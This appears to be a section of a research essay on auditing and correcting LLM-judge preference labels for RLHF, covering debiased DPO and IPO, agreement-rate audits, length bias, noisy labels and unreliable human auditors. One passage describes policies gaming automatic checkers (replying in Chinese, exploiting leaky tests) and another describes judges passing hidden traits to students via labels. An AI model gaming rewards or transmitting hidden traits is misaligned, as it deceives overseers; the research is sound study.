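Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge assesses the answers with 90% accuracy, so it makes 100 mistakes. If the judge flags all 100 wrong answers, it also flags 100 correct ones, and half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is then 0.44, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 human labels used without the judge. If the judge instead flags only 50 of the wrong answers and 50 correct ones, that figure falls to 1.25.

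The theorem covers any judge whose agreement with the human scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. For such a judge, *r*² is at most 0.5, so 1/(1 − *r*²) is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method could do better with the same data than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference.

The result applies only when scores are right-or-wrong and humans label a uniformly random sample. It does not cover methods that accept some bias or tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.

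Their experiments suggest that the limit may overstate the gain in practice. With right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, adding a judge more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge never doubled it. The models are old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model it evaluates, so better judges don't help if the evaluated models improve as fast.

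This limit is compatible with the figure of 2,780 for a judge with 90% agreement. In that case, the average being estimated is 50%, well below the judge's agreement rate, so the theorem's condition does not hold. The condition can hold when a developer uses a second judge to help estimate how often the first agrees with people. If the first judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, and the second is right no more than 85% of the time when predicting whether the first will agree with them, the second judge can at best halve the number of human labels the audit needs. This helps explain why Choi and colleagues found that a second model rarely reduced the need for human labels.

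### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues' method, Debiased DPO, applies the subtraction to the loss. A better estimate of an average does not improve the policy, because the policy still learns from every wrong label.

Let *u* measure how much more the policy favours the first response over the second than it did before training. The ordinary DPO loss ℓ for one pair is −log σ(*u*) if the label picks the first response and −log σ(−*u*) if it picks the second. The corrected loss is

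$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{machine-labelled}} \ell(u_i, M_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_j\big[\ell(u_j, M_j) - \ell(u_j, H_j)\big]$$

The average over the *N* machine-labelled pairs is the ordinary DPO loss. The bracket is the loss under the machine's label minus the loss under the person's, so it is zero when the two labels agree. Subtracting its average removes, in expectation, the effect of the machine's mistakes.

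The density ratio *w* allows for human labels on responses from a different source:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(Y_1\mid X)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(Y_1\mid X)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(Y_2\mid X)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(Y_2\mid X)}$$

π_AI is the probability that the model behind the machine-labelled pairs would write a given response to prompt *X*, and π_Hum is the same probability for the model behind the human-labelled pairs. If each response is twice as probable under the first model, the pair counts four times. In a random audit of a single dataset, *w* is 1 for every pair. The ratio corrects only for differences between responses to the same prompt, so it cannot make human labels on cooking questions representative of health questions.

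A judge that agrees with people more often still reduces the number of human labels needed. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part of the bound that depends on the human sample is proportional to √(ν/*n*), where ν is the rate of disagreement between people and the judge and *n* is the number of human labels. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels keep that part of the bound the same.

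Debiased IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the policy to raise the probability that people prefer its responses to those of a fixed reference policy, normally the policy before training. The judge estimates this probability on fresh responses as training proceeds, and the method subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias:

$$\hat P = \hat P_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} (M_j - H_j)\big(v_j^{(1)} - v_j^{(2)}\big)$$

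Here a label of 1 means the first response is better. The weight *v*⁽¹⁾ is the probability that the current policy would write the first response and the reference policy the second, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pair would write both. For *v*⁽²⁾, the responses assigned to the two policies are swapped. The weights change as the policy learns, and the method clips extreme weights.

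### Experiments with text

To simulate a poor judge, Xia and colleagues took labels they trusted and flipped 40% of them at random. They then restored the original labels on a random 20% of pairs, which would be about 5,000 of the 25,000 training examples in the film-review task. The table shows win rates against the starting policy for film reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. The summarization and dialogue figures are for the less random of two generation settings.

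| Task and method | Starting policy | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, DPO | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarization, DPO | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DPO | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Positive film reviews, IPO | – | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Summarization, IPO | 53.5% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
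| Dialogue, IPO | 48.6% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

Debiased DPO came close to the results of training entirely on trusted labels, which is impressive because it used only a fifth of them. But the label errors were random flips, and the method is meant to remove systematic bias, such as a preference for length. Many of the "human" labels also came from language models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the film reviews, and in the IPO tests on summaries and dialogue, a small Qwen model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Only the DPO tests on summaries and dialogue used human labels, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results of those.

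Two further tests used a real model's labelling mistakes, with a second model supplying the trusted labels in place of people. In dialogue, where the two models agreed on 62% of pairs, Debiased DPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. In summarization, where they agreed on 78%, Debiased IPO raised it only from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training on all the trusted labels reached 84.3%. Agreement of 78% is closer to what developers see in practice, so the smaller gain may be more realistic.

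The experiments also don't include a policy trained on the restored 20% alone for comparison. By the formula for averages, labels with 40% random flips are nearly useless, since adding them to 1,000 human labels gives only as much information as about 1,040 human labels. The policy may have learned mostly from the trusted labels, while the correction mainly cancelled the harm from the bad ones.

### Experiments with images

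In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for image generators. Their loss is the Debiased DPO loss with every *w* equal to 1. They started with human labels for 5,000 pairs of images, kept 1,250 and replaced the other 3,750 with labels from a vision-language model. They fine-tuned two generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, and scored the results with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices.

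| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, no correction | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected mixture matched full human labelling and beat the 1,250 human labels alone, but the differences are small and Pham and colleagues report no margins of error. On a second dataset, SD1.5 scored slightly higher when the labels were mixed without correction. No people judged the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared images for 200 prompts, and chose the corrected SDXL model over the one with full human labels in about 57% of cases and the fully human-labelled one in about 30%.

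Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that matched human choices only about half the time. Labels no better than chance should add nothing, and with SDXL the corrected score was 22.57, the same as with human labels alone. But with SD1.5 the corrected score was 21.90, almost as high as with the much better vision-language model, which is hard to explain. Either the correction helps in some way unrelated to the information in the labels, or differences of 0.14 are partly chance.

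Pham and colleagues also held the human labels at about 1,200 and increased the machine labels from 3,000 to 98,000, which reduced the human share to about 1.2%. The corrected score hardly changed, from 21.91 to 21.89, while the uncorrected one never rose above 21.82 and ended at 21.69. The correction protected the model from the 95,000 extra machine labels, but they brought no benefit. Kim's formula has the same limit for averages. Beyond a certain point, only more human labels improve precision.

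### Does correction count as supervision?

A developer who uses a corrected loss has a better claim to human supervision than one who audits the labels but doesn't use the results. If the auditors had chosen differently, the loss and the policy would have been different without anyone having to intervene. Correction therefore provides much of what the third premise of certification requires. The claim still depends on how the developer collected the human labels and how many there are.

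The audited pairs have to be comparable with the rest, so a random sample works, unlike a targeted one such as RLTHF's. The developer also needs human labels that were not used to build the judge. Pham and colleagues warn that a labelling model trained on the same human labels later used to correct it can learn to reproduce them, which shrinks the correction towards zero even if the model is still wrong elsewhere.

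Correction also treats the human labels as the truth. If hurried auditors favour long answers as much as the judge does, the difference between their labels is zero and the bias remains. Kim states this assumption, as does *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which compared two correction methods on four collections of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to the results from full expert labelling than a small number of expert labels alone did. The method that did better overall was less consistent across datasets, so an average gain does not guarantee an improvement on any particular dataset.

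The most serious problem is noise when the audit is small. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Unaudited pairs keep the machine's label, and an audited pair gets

$$M + \frac{N}{n}(H - M)$$

where *N* counts all the pairs, audited or not. If people audit a quarter of the pairs, a machine label of 0 that a person changes to 1 becomes 4, and a 1 that a person changes to 0 becomes −3. In a 1% audit, these values are 100 and −99. A slip by one auditor on a pair the judge had labelled correctly would then push the policy about as hard as 100 ordinary labels, in the wrong direction.

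Rare mistakes have the same problem. Suppose people audit a random 1% of the health dataset, which has 100 dangerous-dose labels. On average the audit includes one of these labels, and its correction counts 100 times, which offsets all 100. But a developer trains on only one audit. There is a 37% chance that it includes none of the dangerous labels, so nothing offsets them, and a 26% chance that it includes two or more, so the policy overcorrects.

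The bad labels also stay in the dataset, because the correction is part of the loss. Anyone who downloads the dataset and trains with ordinary DPO gets the judge's biases in full. If the audit was large enough, the developer could fairly call the corrected training run human-supervised, but not the dataset.

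## Errors a passing audit can miss

An agreement rate measures how often people and the judge disagree, but not what the disagreements have in common. Two sets of machine labels can therefore score the same in an audit yet produce very different policies.

### Scattered errors and a consistent bias

Suppose auditors label 1,000 random pairs and prefer the longer answer in exactly half of them. Two judges each agree with the auditors on 800 pairs. The scattered judge errs only on pairs where people are almost evenly split, and its mistakes favour longer and shorter answers equally often. The length-biased judge errs only by choosing the longer answer when the auditors chose the shorter one.

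| | Scattered judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly chose the longer answer | 100 | 200 |
| Wrongly chose the shorter answer | 100 | 0 |
| Chose the longer answer overall | 50% | 70% |

The scattered judge does limited harm. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two rewards only ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, apart, so a policy that learns to write B instead of A loses little reward.

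The length-biased judge is much worse. A reward model that saw only which answer was longer would give the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, extra points if trained on the judge's labels, and none if trained on the auditors' labels. A real reward model also takes the text as input, but it will probably still give long answers some extra reward, which the policy can gain by padding. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose working conditions push their judgments in one direction. It argues that a reward model is likely to learn a consistent shift in the labels, and that training the policy can then make the shift more visible.

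Auditors can often catch a bias like this without any extra labels. A 300-pair audit with 80% agreement has about 60 disagreements. If length plays no part in them, the judge will usually have chosen the longer answer in 22 to 38, so a judge that chose it in all 60 is obviously biased. Every audit report should break down the disagreements this way for each known bias in LLM judges. But auditors can only check for biases they think of, and a developer who tests 20 features at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

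### A bad topic in a good dataset

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 health pairs are about drug interactions, and the judge gets half of them wrong. On everything else, it disagrees with people 20% of the time. The overall disagreement rate is

$$0.99\times 20\% + 0.01\times 50\% = 20.3\%$$

which is almost the same as if the topic were fine. A random audit of 300 pairs will contain about three on drug interactions, with one or two errors among about 60 disagreements. There is a 5% chance that it contains none at all. Nobody reading the results would have any reason to worry about drug interactions, although the labels on that topic are no better than coin flips.

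The problem is easy to find if auditors suspect a particular topic. They can draw 20 random pairs from that topic and flag it if they disagree with more than seven of the labels. This test catches a topic with 50% disagreement 87% of the time and wrongly flags one with 20% disagreement 3% of the time. A random audit of the whole dataset would need about 2,000 pairs to include 20 on drug interactions.

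Checking 20 pairs from each of 100 such topics also takes 2,000 audits, and about three topics with sound labels would fail the audit by chance. This is another reason to reserve separate samples for the few most dangerous topics.

### What a high agreement rate leaves open

Yue and Vance (2026) proved in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that even very high agreement is weak evidence about the patterns in a set of labels. They studied toxicity labels on online comments, not preferences, but the same mathematics applies to any yes-or-no label.

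One study used 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labelled to test whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread of replies. Toxicity falls slightly according to the crowd's labels, by 0.12 percentage points per level, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

The word "you" was the main cause of Haiku's error in the trend. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku flagged more of them. When Yue and Vance changed every "you" to the third person in a 5% sample, about two thirds of the error disappeared.

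The proof relies on the fact that agreement statistics depend on how many mistakes a labeller makes, but not on where it makes them. If the false alarms fall on the deepest comments and the missed toxic comments are near the top, toxicity appears to rise with depth. Reversing those positions makes it appear to fall, without changing kappa. With a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, labels from a labeller that flags as many comments as the crowd could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is from −3.02 to +7.12.

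These are worst cases, and real labellers mostly did better. In six of the seven comment collections that Yue and Vance examined, labellers with higher agreement tended to distort the trend less. No labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a pattern. But agreement was a poor guide for choosing among the language models. The table compares seven of them, each set to flag about as many comments as the crowd did.

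| Model | Kappa | Error in the trend, points per level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | +0.19 |

The two models that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most, so a researcher who chose the labeller with the highest kappa would have chosen the worst one for measuring it. Correcting Haiku's labels with its overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level.

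A similar problem can arise in preference data, where a reward model learns how people's choices vary with features of the responses, such as length, tone and confidence. Errors unrelated to a feature only weaken the pattern the model learns, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong, but errors that vary with the feature can create a false pattern or reverse a real one. Yue and Vance point out that checking agreement separately at each depth would reveal the true trend. A label audit can likewise report agreement separately for pairs with small, medium and large differences in length, which is far more informative than measuring the overall rate more precisely.

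### Why more judges are no substitute for people

Developers often have several models label each pair and keep only the labels they all agree on. This works well if the models make independent mistakes. Three models that are each wrong 20% of the time will all agree on 52% of pairs, and only 1.5% of those shared labels will be wrong. But if the three models make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair and still be wrong on 20%.

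The grammar audit described earlier is closer to the bad case, because the human consensus disagreed with 7 of the 31 labels on which three LLM judges had agreed. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have to be wrong about 40% of the time to produce that result. More likely, they were wrong less often than that but shared many of their errors.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this overlap on a larger scale. They gave 32 models 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Two ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third asks which of two explanations fits a story better. Each question already had answers from 100 people. Li and colleagues compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would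 come as close to the full human distribution as the models did.

The whole panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three collections. It was equivalent to about two independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers. A different panel of 32 models was equivalent to only 1.5 people on toxicity labels.

Adding more models hardly helps. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then *k* judges are worth

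$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, 32 judges are worth 2.4 and a thousand are worth 2.5. Averaging removes the mistakes peculiar to one model, but the mistakes that all the models share remain. Li and colleagues estimate that no number of additional judges like these would raise the panel's value above about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

A better choice of models can help somewhat. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that made different mistakes. This raised their measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Developers who use several judges should therefore choose ones that make different mistakes, even if some are less accurate.

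None of these tasks involved choosing the better of two chatbot responses, so the exact numbers may not apply to that task. But LLM judges are known to share biases there too, including a preference for longer responses. If all 32 judges prefer padded answers, their unanimous verdicts will make the labels look more reliable than they are. People have to label some of the pairs to detect this.

### Traits that item-by-item review cannot see

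An auditor who looks at the right pairs can at least see a length-biased judge's mistakes, but would see no sign of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data whose content has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) follows their procedure. The researchers train a "teacher" model to favour an animal, have it write sequences of numbers, filter the sequences, and train a "student" model on them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) summarises the original result as students acquiring the teacher's trait from its numbers or code even after filtering. A person checking those numbers line by line would find nothing about animals.

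In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge can pass on a trait through its choices alone, even though it writes none of the text. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and the judge, a copy of the same model that had been told it loved a certain animal, scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences became a preference pair. Training on these pairs made the student favour the animal more than a control model did, and reversing the labels made it favour the animal less. In some cases, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect.

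The experiment differs greatly from normal labelling. The score was the difference between the judge's probabilities with and without the instruction about the animal, which removes everything the biased and neutral judges have in common. The effect was weak for pandas, and Magistrali and colleagues did only preliminary tests with judges that give their verdicts in words.

Kim and Choi used a more realistic setup, training small student models by reinforcement learning with the judge's whole score as the reward. The students wrote invented words or numbers, and Kim and Choi compared pairs of training runs whose judges favoured different animals. The judge's preference for an animal reached the student in 17 of 48 experimental settings, but the effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's actual answers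 did not measurably change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. However, they tested judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that some of these undesirable traits appeared in the student's answers.

An agreement rate can't detect the signal in the number experiments, because people have no reason to prefer either response and so there is no human label for the judge to contradict. In ordinary data, a similar signal could go unnoticed in close calls, where an auditor would accept either choice. Nobody has shown that this happens by accident in commercial preference data, and the effects in these experiments are modest. Still, the experiments give developers some reason not to use the same model as both judge and policy.

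A different judge does not remove the risk entirely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that certain subsets of a public preference dataset can make different student models sycophantic (too eager to please the user), and presents a method that can detect such traits by examining a dataset as a whole. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues, however, that some hidden signals are harder to audit than others, depending on where in the model they travel. Developers should therefore also test the trained policy for unwanted traits, including ones that seem unrelated to the training data. Small amounts of deliberately corrupted data can also matter, and a random audit may include little or none of it.

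### What label errors do to the policy

Random errors are the easiest kind to study, because researchers can flip some existing labels at random. These flips should mostly shrink the gaps between rewards. For example, flipping 20% of the labels reduces a gap of one point to 0.57.

Experiments broadly support this, although random errors can also produce a model with a consistent bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on conversations with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference for a small model, while the same drop in a larger one took 33%. The correlation between scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information about preferences.

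*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found more tolerance for label errors. A reward model trained with 25% random label corruption scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, and was still competitive with a model trained on the original data. With completely random labels, the score fell to 0.532, close to chance.

The effect of wrong labels on a policy depends heavily on the training method. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 20% or 40% of the labels and compared the trained policies with the model they started from, which had been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The table shows win rates in four settings for ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO, a version designed to tolerate bad labels.

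| Setting | Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| 1 | Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| 2 | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| 2 | Dr. DPO | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 3 | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| 3 | Dr. DPO | 80.2% | 77.7% | 68.2% |
| 4 | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| 4 | Dr. DPO | 82.9% | 80.1% | 70.5% |

Even with 40% of the labels flipped, DPO still beat the starting model more than half the time, but it lost much of its advantage. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured win rates against a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30%, while the paper's own method stayed above 53%. On safety data, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, and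 that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as length, which is more like a real judge's behaviour, and DPO's performance again declined rapidly.

Real labelling mistakes can be even worse. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), small language models wrote example answers and compared responses to train larger models on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. The larger models trained on the flawed examples outperformed the small models that wrote them, but adding DPO on the small models' comparisons brought little or no further improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

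Bad comparisons were a large part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced them with comparisons based on the correct answers on the mathematics task, DPO improved the model even though it had started from flawed examples. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needed a strong penalty on changes to the model to keep it from learning the labeller's mistakes, but the penalty also kept it from unlearning the mistakes in the examples. Using the comparisons to replace bad examples and then repeating the supervised training worked better, including when the comparisons came from people working under time pressure. Ye and colleagues note that errors from weak models and hurried people tend to be systematic, so methods built for random noise may not handle them well.

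Other studies show that quite poor labels can still be useful. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a simple classifier on 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label 50,000 more. On the conversations in HH-RLHF, its labels matched the original ones only 57–62% of the time. DPO on these labels still improved all five models tested, though less than DPO on all 50,000 original labels. The 50,000 classifier labels were as useful as between 1,000 and 2,500 original ones.

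Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates such errors better than DPO. IPO beat training on the original labels for three of the five models, but for two of them it did worse than the model before preference training. IPO may appear more tolerant partly because it learned little from either set of labels.

In simulated control tasks, the link between agreement and results is even weaker. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run, using preferences from people or from a program. The two sets of labels did not have to agree strongly to produce similar performance. Training only on examples where people agreed with one another helped little. This is weak evidence about language models, because a walking body is far simpler than a chatbot, but it fits with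 Lee and colleagues' finding that agreement only loosely predicts policy quality.

Part of the explanation may be whether the policy can exploit the mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on reinforcement learning with automatic answer checkers, reports that systematic errors act much like random noise if the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one coding experiment, leaky tests raised the reward during training without changing accuracy on new problems. In another, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to reply in Chinese. A developer cannot tell from an agreement rate whether the judge's errors are the kind a policy can exploit.

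### Can consequences set the agreement threshold?

The best way to justify an agreement threshold would be to show that labels below it produce an unacceptable policy. *Checking the Checkers* comes closest to providing such a threshold. It reports that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But its tasks had correct answers. Lee and colleagues' judges improved their policies with only 69–78% agreement, because on preferences a judge can disagree with one person and still make a reasonable choice.

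The flip experiments cannot provide a general threshold either. In the four settings in the table, flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by between 5 and 8.5 points, but lowered Dr. DPO's by at most 2.8. A developer willing to lose up to three points would therefore reject these labels for DPO but accept them for Dr. DPO.

A 20% flip rate and 80% agreement are also on different scales. In the earlier example of a deliberately spoiled batch, flipping a random 20% of the labels lowered agreement from 80% to 68%. A finding that DPO tolerates 20% noise therefore doesn't justify setting the threshold at 80%.

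A developer can estimate, for one project, the rate of agreement with human labels below which quality drops too far. The developer takes several thousand pairs with good human labels and has the judge label them too. Restoring the human label on a random quarter, half or three quarters of the judge's mistakes creates datasets with different agreement rates but the same kinds of error. The developer then trains a small policy on each dataset and has people compare the results. This takes several training runs and a lot of human evaluation, so it makes sense mainly for large projects. The threshold would apply only to that task, judge and training method, and a policy with a good average win rate could still fail on drug interactions.

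### When an audit expires

An audit measures how one judge, under one set of instructions, labelled one collection of pairs. If the developer changes any of these, the old agreement rate may no longer apply.

Even a small change to the judge's instructions can change its mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the error in the trend by 0.29 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself also increased the error, as did letting it reason for longer before answering. Running the original prompt again in a later batch changed only 2.4% of Haiku's flags. An audit can therefore remain useful while the judge is unchanged, but an edited judge needs a new audit even if the edit improves agreement.

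The judge may also change without the developer's knowledge. Li and colleagues note that the model name they requested from a service does not prove which version the provider ran. Developers can check for such changes by having the judge relabel a fixed set of pairs from time to time.

New prompts from users change the mix of topics, and training changes the responses. Each round of training usually uses new responses from the latest policy, as Ye and colleagues did. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 88% of pairs with similar lengths, but only 60% of pairs with very different lengths. If 10% of the first round's pairs differ greatly in length, overall agreement is about 85%. If the policy learns to write long answers because the judge rates them higher, and the share of such pairs rises to 50%, agreement falls to 74% with the same judge.

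Auditing a few hundred random pairs in every round would catch a decline this large. With 300 audits in each round, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, well below the drop of 11.

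## How reliable the human auditors are

An audit treats the auditor's choice as the correct label, so a good judge can fail because the auditors were careless, or a bad one can pass because they copied its labels. Even careful auditors can give unstable labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often give answers without holding a real opinion, especially on questions of value. Removing the least consistent annotators from existing RLHF data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A judge's agreement rate can therefore depend on whose labels the developer counts. Careful people also disagree, but many audit errors come from how the developer runs the audit.

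### Blind audits and reviews

In a blind audit, a person labels the pair before seeing the machine's choice, while in a review, the person sees the machine's choice first and approves or rejects it.

Suppose a person and the judge would agree on 75% of pairs in a blind audit. In a review, the person accepts the machine's choice without thought on 40% of pairs and judges the rest properly. The measured agreement rate is

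$$0.40\times 100\% + 0.60\times 75\% = 85\%$$

The extra ten points come entirely from the reviewer's habits. With a 75% threshold, a judge would pass even if people really agreed with it on only 59% of pairs. Reviewing more pairs would make the measured agreement rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Careless blind auditors cause the opposite error. If they choose at random on 40% of pairs, they match the judge on half of those.

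| Agreement if everyone paid attention | Blind audit, 40% random choices | Review, 40% accepted without thought |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 76% |
| 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 90% | 74% | 94% |

Careless auditors make a decent judge look worse in a blind audit, so the developer may lose a good dataset. In a review, they make every judge look better, and bad datasets pass. This is reason enough to base a certificate on blind labels.

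### How suggestions change people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, crowdworkers assigned topics to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a topic counted if at least three chose it. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw topics suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

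The blind groups chose 40% of the topics that GPT-4 suggested, and the groups that saw the suggestions chose 81–87%. This raised GPT-4's measured accuracy. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed topics and false alarms, was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. The number of excerpts labelled with one topic, people basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

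A developer would have struggled to notice the problem. People with suggestions took slightly longer, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, and most felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the blind group. The five annotators were also unanimous more often, which many researchers would take as a sign of quality.

Machine suggestions probably sway reviewers of machine preferences too, because close preference pairs, like these topic labels, have several defensible answers. The size of the effect may differ, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

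*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested which mistakes reviewers miss. The researchers planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, then asked 2,784 people to check the figures. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the annotation rules, although every screen showed the rules. Every reviewer saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made alone. The results suggest that a reviewer could spot a wrong date in a preferred answer and still miss a breach of the labelling guidelines.

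Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms. A preference review that requires a written reason only for rejecting the machine's choice creates the same incentive to approve.

Asking for reasons on every pair removes that incentive, but the reasons are weak evidence of independent judgment, because people can write a plausible defence of a label they did not choose. In the first experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 crowdworkers chose between two responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and their explanations were as long as genuine ones. One person chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called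 the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The page showed only one response, so missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was careless.

Suggestions can still help if auditors see them only after making their own judgment. Annotators worked this way for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels traits of speakers from what they say. The model's output then helped them find some labels they had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests the speaker is one. Preference auditors could do the same, and the developer could record both the blind answer and any later change. Only the blind answers should count towards the agreement rate, but the developer can use the later ones to correct the dataset.

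### Auditors who use language models

Hiding the judge's choice from auditors achieves little if they paste the pair into a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. The share could be lower for preference labels, because choosing between A and B takes less effort than writing, but chatbots have become far better since 2023, which could raise it. There seems to be no reliable recent estimate for preference labels. Asking auditors for written reasons probably increases the temptation to use a chatbot, because they then have to write as well as choose.

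Suppose 30% of the audit labels secretly come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge on 95% of pairs, while honest auditors agree with the judge on 75%. The measured agreement rate is then 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75%, or 81%, which is six points above the honest auditors' rate. The missing disagreements matter more than this increase because, if the chatbot and the judge both favour long answers, the copied labels hide the pattern that a breakdown by length should reveal. Copied labels also weaken the corrections described earlier, which rely on differences between human and machine labels.

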